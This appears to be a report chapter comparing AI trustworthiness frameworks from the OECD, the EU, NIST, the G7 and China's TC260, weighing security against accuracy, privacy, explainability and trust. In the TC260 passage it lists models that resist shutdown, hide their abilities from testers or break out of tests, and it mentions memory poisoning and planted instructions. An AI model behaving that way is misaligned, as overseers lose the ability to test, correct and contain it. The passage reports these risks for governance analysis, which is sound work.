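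The European Commission's expert group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in the same year, before the assessment list described earlier. Bezombes and colleagues list the guidelines' seven requirements: people's ability to make their own choices and oversee the system, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fair treatment of different groups, effects on society and the environment, and accountability. The expert group put resistance to attack under technical robustness and safety, along with accuracy and reliability, instead of making security a separate requirement.

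NIST's AI Risk Management Framework describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair, with harmful bias managed. Resilience means returning to normal after an unexpected event. NIST counts it as part of security, which also includes avoiding attacks and protecting against them.

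The G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct of October 2023 lists eleven voluntary actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. One is to invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders. The code covers what developers do, so the benefits office cannot apply it to its own assistant, but the office could ask the model company how it protects the model's parameters from the company's own staff.

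| Framework | Place of security | Place of privacy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Shares a principle with robustness and safety | With fairness, under human rights |
| EU expert group | Part of "technical robustness and safety" | With data governance |
| NIST | A separate characteristic, with resilience | A separate characteristic |
| G7 Hiroshima code | One of eleven actions | With intellectual property, in another action |

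These differences affect what an organisation might overlook. An office that reports on "robustness, security and safety" in one paragraph could write at length about error rates and never mention attackers. A separate heading for security would make that gap obvious. But separate headings can also divide work that overlaps, since the office's log matters for security, privacy and accountability. The OECD asks readers to consider its principles "as a whole".

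### China's framework and the word ānquán

China's main cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, publishes a framework on AI every September. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe version 2.0 as the joint work of government bodies, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, under the guidance of China's internet regulator. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that this version introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on how intelligent a system is and where and how widely people use it.

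Version 2.0 also added an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI. The first is human control, meaning that people should keep the final decision at critical stages. The European expert group also listed human oversight first.

Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) dates TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) to 14 September 2026. The Chinese word *ānquán* covers both safety and security. It is translated as "safety" in the framework's official English title but as part of "cybersecurity" in the committee's name, so an English reader could easily think the framework is only about accidents.

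TC260 puts both accidents and attacks in a single category, risks inherent in the technology. The category includes invented answers, bias, weak robustness, planted instructions, poisoning and leaks of personal data. TC260's definition of poisoning includes tampering with document stores and with an agent's memory, so it would cover a false entry in the benefits office's store of rules. The category also includes models that resist being shut down, hide their abilities from testers or break out of a test into real systems.

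This arrangement avoids the argument over whether an agent's unintended behaviour belongs in a security assessment, but an assessor must still establish whether an attacker was involved, because deleting a false rule does not stop the person who planted it from planting another. Anyone comparing the Chinese framework with a European one should therefore match individual risks rather than headings.

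The framework is not binding, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), calls it a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to. It may also turn into firmer rules quickly. Sheehan and Singer report that, ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on risk levels.

### Is security a precondition of everything else?

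Some people give security a special place among these properties. Their argument has four steps:

1. An assurance about an AI system, such as a fairness test, describes the system as it was on the day of the test.
2. An attacker who controls the system can later change its model, data or settings.
3. The changed system may no longer have the property that the testers found.
4. Nobody can therefore rely on the test without knowing that the system is secure.

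Suppose the benefits office tests its ranking system for housing claims in January and finds that it treats people of every nationality alike. In March, someone steals the contractor's password and retrains the model to rank claimants from one country lower. The January result is still accurate for the system that was tested, but it is no longer useful to claimants because the model has changed.

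This argument has a limit, because a secure system can still be unfair. The ranking system learned from the office's past decisions. If caseworkers used to refuse people with foreign documents more often, the model will probably learn to do the same, even without an attack. Strong access controls would then protect an unfair model from tampering. Security is not enough for trustworthiness, and the argument does not claim that it is. NIST gives "highly secure but unfair systems" as an example of an undesirable outcome.

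An AI system can be accurate and fair without being secure. For example, a village library could run its book recommendations on a server with no password, and if nobody touched the server, the recommendations could stay accurate and fair for three years. But the library would have no good reason to expect this to last.

A simple formula puts the point more exactly. Let a be the chance of a successful attack in the coming year, q the chance that a property holds without an attack, and r the chance that it holds after one. Then

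chance that the property holds = (1 − a) × q + a × r

If the library is 95% sure that its recommendations are fair, and any attack would ruin them, a 2% chance of attack lowers that figure to about 93%, and a 40% chance lowers it to 57%. Weak security therefore reduces other assurances by an amount that depends on how likely an attack is, and the claim that no other assurance holds without security is too strong. The reduction also depends on the type of attack. A thief who copies the benefits office's case files seriously harms privacy but doesn't change how fair the rankings are, so r equals q.

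One could argue on similar grounds that other properties come first. NIST treats being valid and reliable as the base for the rest, since a system that does not work is not worth trusting, however well protected it is. Security also depends on the other properties. ANSSI and its partners write that the opacity of most AI systems makes it harder to find the cause of an error or investigate a possible incident. Bezombes and colleagues describe security and the other properties as supporting each other, and they worry that standards bodies will handle trustworthiness separately in their AI work and their cybersecurity work. One assessor might then confirm that a caseworker can overrule the ranking system, and another that its passwords are strong, while neither checks who can disable the caseworker's override.

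The argument is most useful for deciding what to protect. For each assurance it relies on, the office can ask who could undo it. The fairness test depends on the model staying the same, so the office should record a checksum of the model file in January and compare it every month. If the contractor retrains the model, the checksum will change, and the office will know to repeat the test.

### Robust training and accuracy

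Robust training, which trains a model on altered examples to harden it against evasion, is the best-measured case of a conflict between properties. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained the same image-recognition network with and without it. The network sorted small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and lorries. The attack could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a change people barely notice.

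| Training | Correct on ordinary images | Correct on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Robust | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Robust training made the network far harder to fool, but it also made nearly three times as many mistakes when nobody was attacking it.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that such a loss is sometimes unavoidable. They considered an artificial task with one strong clue, which is right with probability p, and many weak clues, which together are almost always right but which an attacker can reverse. A model that is wrong on a share δ of ordinary inputs can be right on at most

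p ÷ (1 − p) × δ

of attacked inputs. If the strong clue is right 95% of the time, a model with 99% ordinary accuracy can be right on at most 0.95 ÷ 0.05 × 1%, or 19%, of attacked inputs. A model that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

Accuracy and robustness may not conflict for photographs. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness*, measured the distance between differently labelled images in several standard datasets. The distances were large enough that a model could in principle be both accurate and robust, so the failure to achieve both seems to come from the training methods.

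Later results support this to some extent. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a network that correctly classified 93.7% of ordinary images and 73.7% of attacked ones, with the same ten categories and the same limit on changes. The network was much larger than the 2018 one and learned from a huge number of artificial images, but its accuracy on ordinary images was still slightly below what the 2018 network achieved without robust training. The conflict between accuracy and robustness had become much smaller, but the NIST attack taxonomy of 2025 still describes a loss of accuracy as the usual result of robust training.

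Whether robust training is worth the lost accuracy depends on how many inputs come from attackers. With the 2018 figures, it reduces the total number of mistakes only if attackers alter more than about 16% of images. With the 2024 network in place of the 2018 robust one, the threshold falls to about 2%. This is a rough comparison between different experiments, and it counts every mistake as equally serious. A scanner that looks for weapons might need robust training even if only one bag in a million belonged to an attacker, because missing that weapon could do far more harm than other mistakes.

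Robust training can also harm privacy. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tested whether robust training made it easier to carry out membership inference attacks, which reveal whose records were in the training data. The attackers' advantage, the measure explained earlier, rose by up to 4.5 times. Robust training tends to fit the model more closely to each training example, which makes those examples easier to identify. A hospital that hardened its scan-reading model against altered images might therefore expose more about the patients whose scans were used to train it.

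### Explanations, logs and off-switches

The OECD wants people harmed by an AI system to get enough information to challenge its output. But explanations can also help someone copy the model. Suppose a linear filter has 1,000 features, like the one used earlier to explain evasion. An attacker who sees only its scores needs 1,001 well-chosen answers to work out the 1,000 weights and the constant. The attacker needs only one answer if it comes with an explanation that gives the weight of every feature.

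In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) found a similar effect in more complex models. They needed far fewer queries to copy a model from explanations of how strongly each part of an input affects its output than from its predictions alone.

The benefits office can avoid much of this conflict by giving reasons in words. A claimant who reads "your declared rent is above the limit for your area" can check the figure and appeal. The sentence reveals very little about the model's weights, although somebody who collected thousands of such sentences would learn more.

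Logs cause a more ordinary conflict, between traceability and privacy. ANSSI and its partners recommend keeping actions on the system traceable, but also removing or disguising identities in data where necessary. Bezombes and colleagues point out that logs probably contain sensitive data and need protection of their own. The office's drafting assistant stores every prompt for twelve months, and each prompt includes a case file. At 300 emails a day and 250 working days a year, the log holds 75,000 prompts, which might make it a more attractive target for a thief than the case database.

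Suppose the office deletes full prompts after 60 days and keeps only a record of which account opened which file. The log would then hold about 12,000 prompts. But if a claimant complained about a strange letter after four months, the office could no longer rerun the prompt without the attachment to check whether a planted instruction was responsible. Replacing names with codes would help less than it seems to, because a medical letter can identify someone without naming them. The office should base the retention period on how long its past problems took to come to light.

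Safety measures can create security weaknesses too. The OECD asks for mechanisms to override or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm, and version 2.0 of the Chinese framework suggests "one-click control" for extreme situations. Anyone who gains access to the off-switch can stop the service. This is a minor risk for an assistant that drafts letters but a serious one for a system that balances an electricity grid, so the switch needs its own access controls, and those controls need testing.

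### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude people have towards a system, and trustworthiness is a quality of the system that justifies this attitude. Either can exist without the other. Staff may trust a bad assistant because it writes fluently, or distrust a good one because a previous one worked poorly.

ANSSI and its partners want to build trust partly so that people will adopt AI. They warn that attacks could threaten its future use, and they ask policymakers to support security certification "to foster trust" in models and applications. The OECD also links trustworthiness with adoption and hopes to get companies to compete on trustworthiness. This aim is fine as long as the trust follows from real improvements.

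Extra trust can outweigh an improvement in a system if it leads people to check the output less carefully. Suppose 2% of the assistant's drafts contain a serious mistake and caseworkers catch 90% of these, so 0.2% of letters go out wrong. After a security review, the contractor cuts the rate of serious mistakes to 1% and the office receives a certificate. If reassured caseworkers now catch only 60% of the mistakes, 0.4% of letters go out wrong, twice as many as before, even though the assistant itself is more trustworthy.

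The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in a 2013 talk, *What we don't understand about trust*, that people's trust in something should depend on whether it is trustworthy, and that more trust is the wrong goal. For the benefits office, this would mean telling caseworkers what kinds of mistake the assistant still makes, even if that lowers their opinion of it.

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2024) make a related criticism of EU policy in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act*. They argue that the Act relies on too simple an idea of trust because it treats an AI system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. After reviewing research on trust in AI in the public sector, they find it uncertain whether the EU can produce public trust this way. They also warn that people's trust may not match how trustworthy the systems are.

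For example, the ranking system's provider could judge the remaining risk of a wrong ranking acceptable because mistakes are rare and a caseworker decides every claim. A claimant who waited four months because of one of those mistakes might see no reason to trust the office, especially if nobody explained the delay. The provider judged the risk across thousands of claims, but the claimant wants to know whether the office will treat her properly and put things right if it does not.

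Supporters of the Act can reply that a law has to regulate something an authority can check, such as a list of risks and the measures against them, rather than an attitude. The Act also contains duties that go beyond the level of risk, such as human oversight and transparency, which help people decide whether their trust is justified.

Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino (2023) defend part of this approach in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*. They think judgements about acceptable risk can promote trustworthiness if they are reasonable, the values behind them are stated openly, and the people affected have a meaningful say. This defence answers the criticism only if claimants get that say. The Act leaves the judgement mainly to the provider, and the office would have to consult claimants on its own initiative.

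Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and member of the European expert group, raised a more basic objection in 2019. He wrote that only people can be trustworthy and that "trustworthy AI" makes no sense as an idea. The group's guidelines partly anticipate this by applying the term to the people and processes around a system as well as to the technology. The claimants never deal with the assistant directly, so they have to decide whether to trust the office with a new address. That depends on who can read the file, whether the office admits its mistakes and how quickly it warns someone whose address has leaked.
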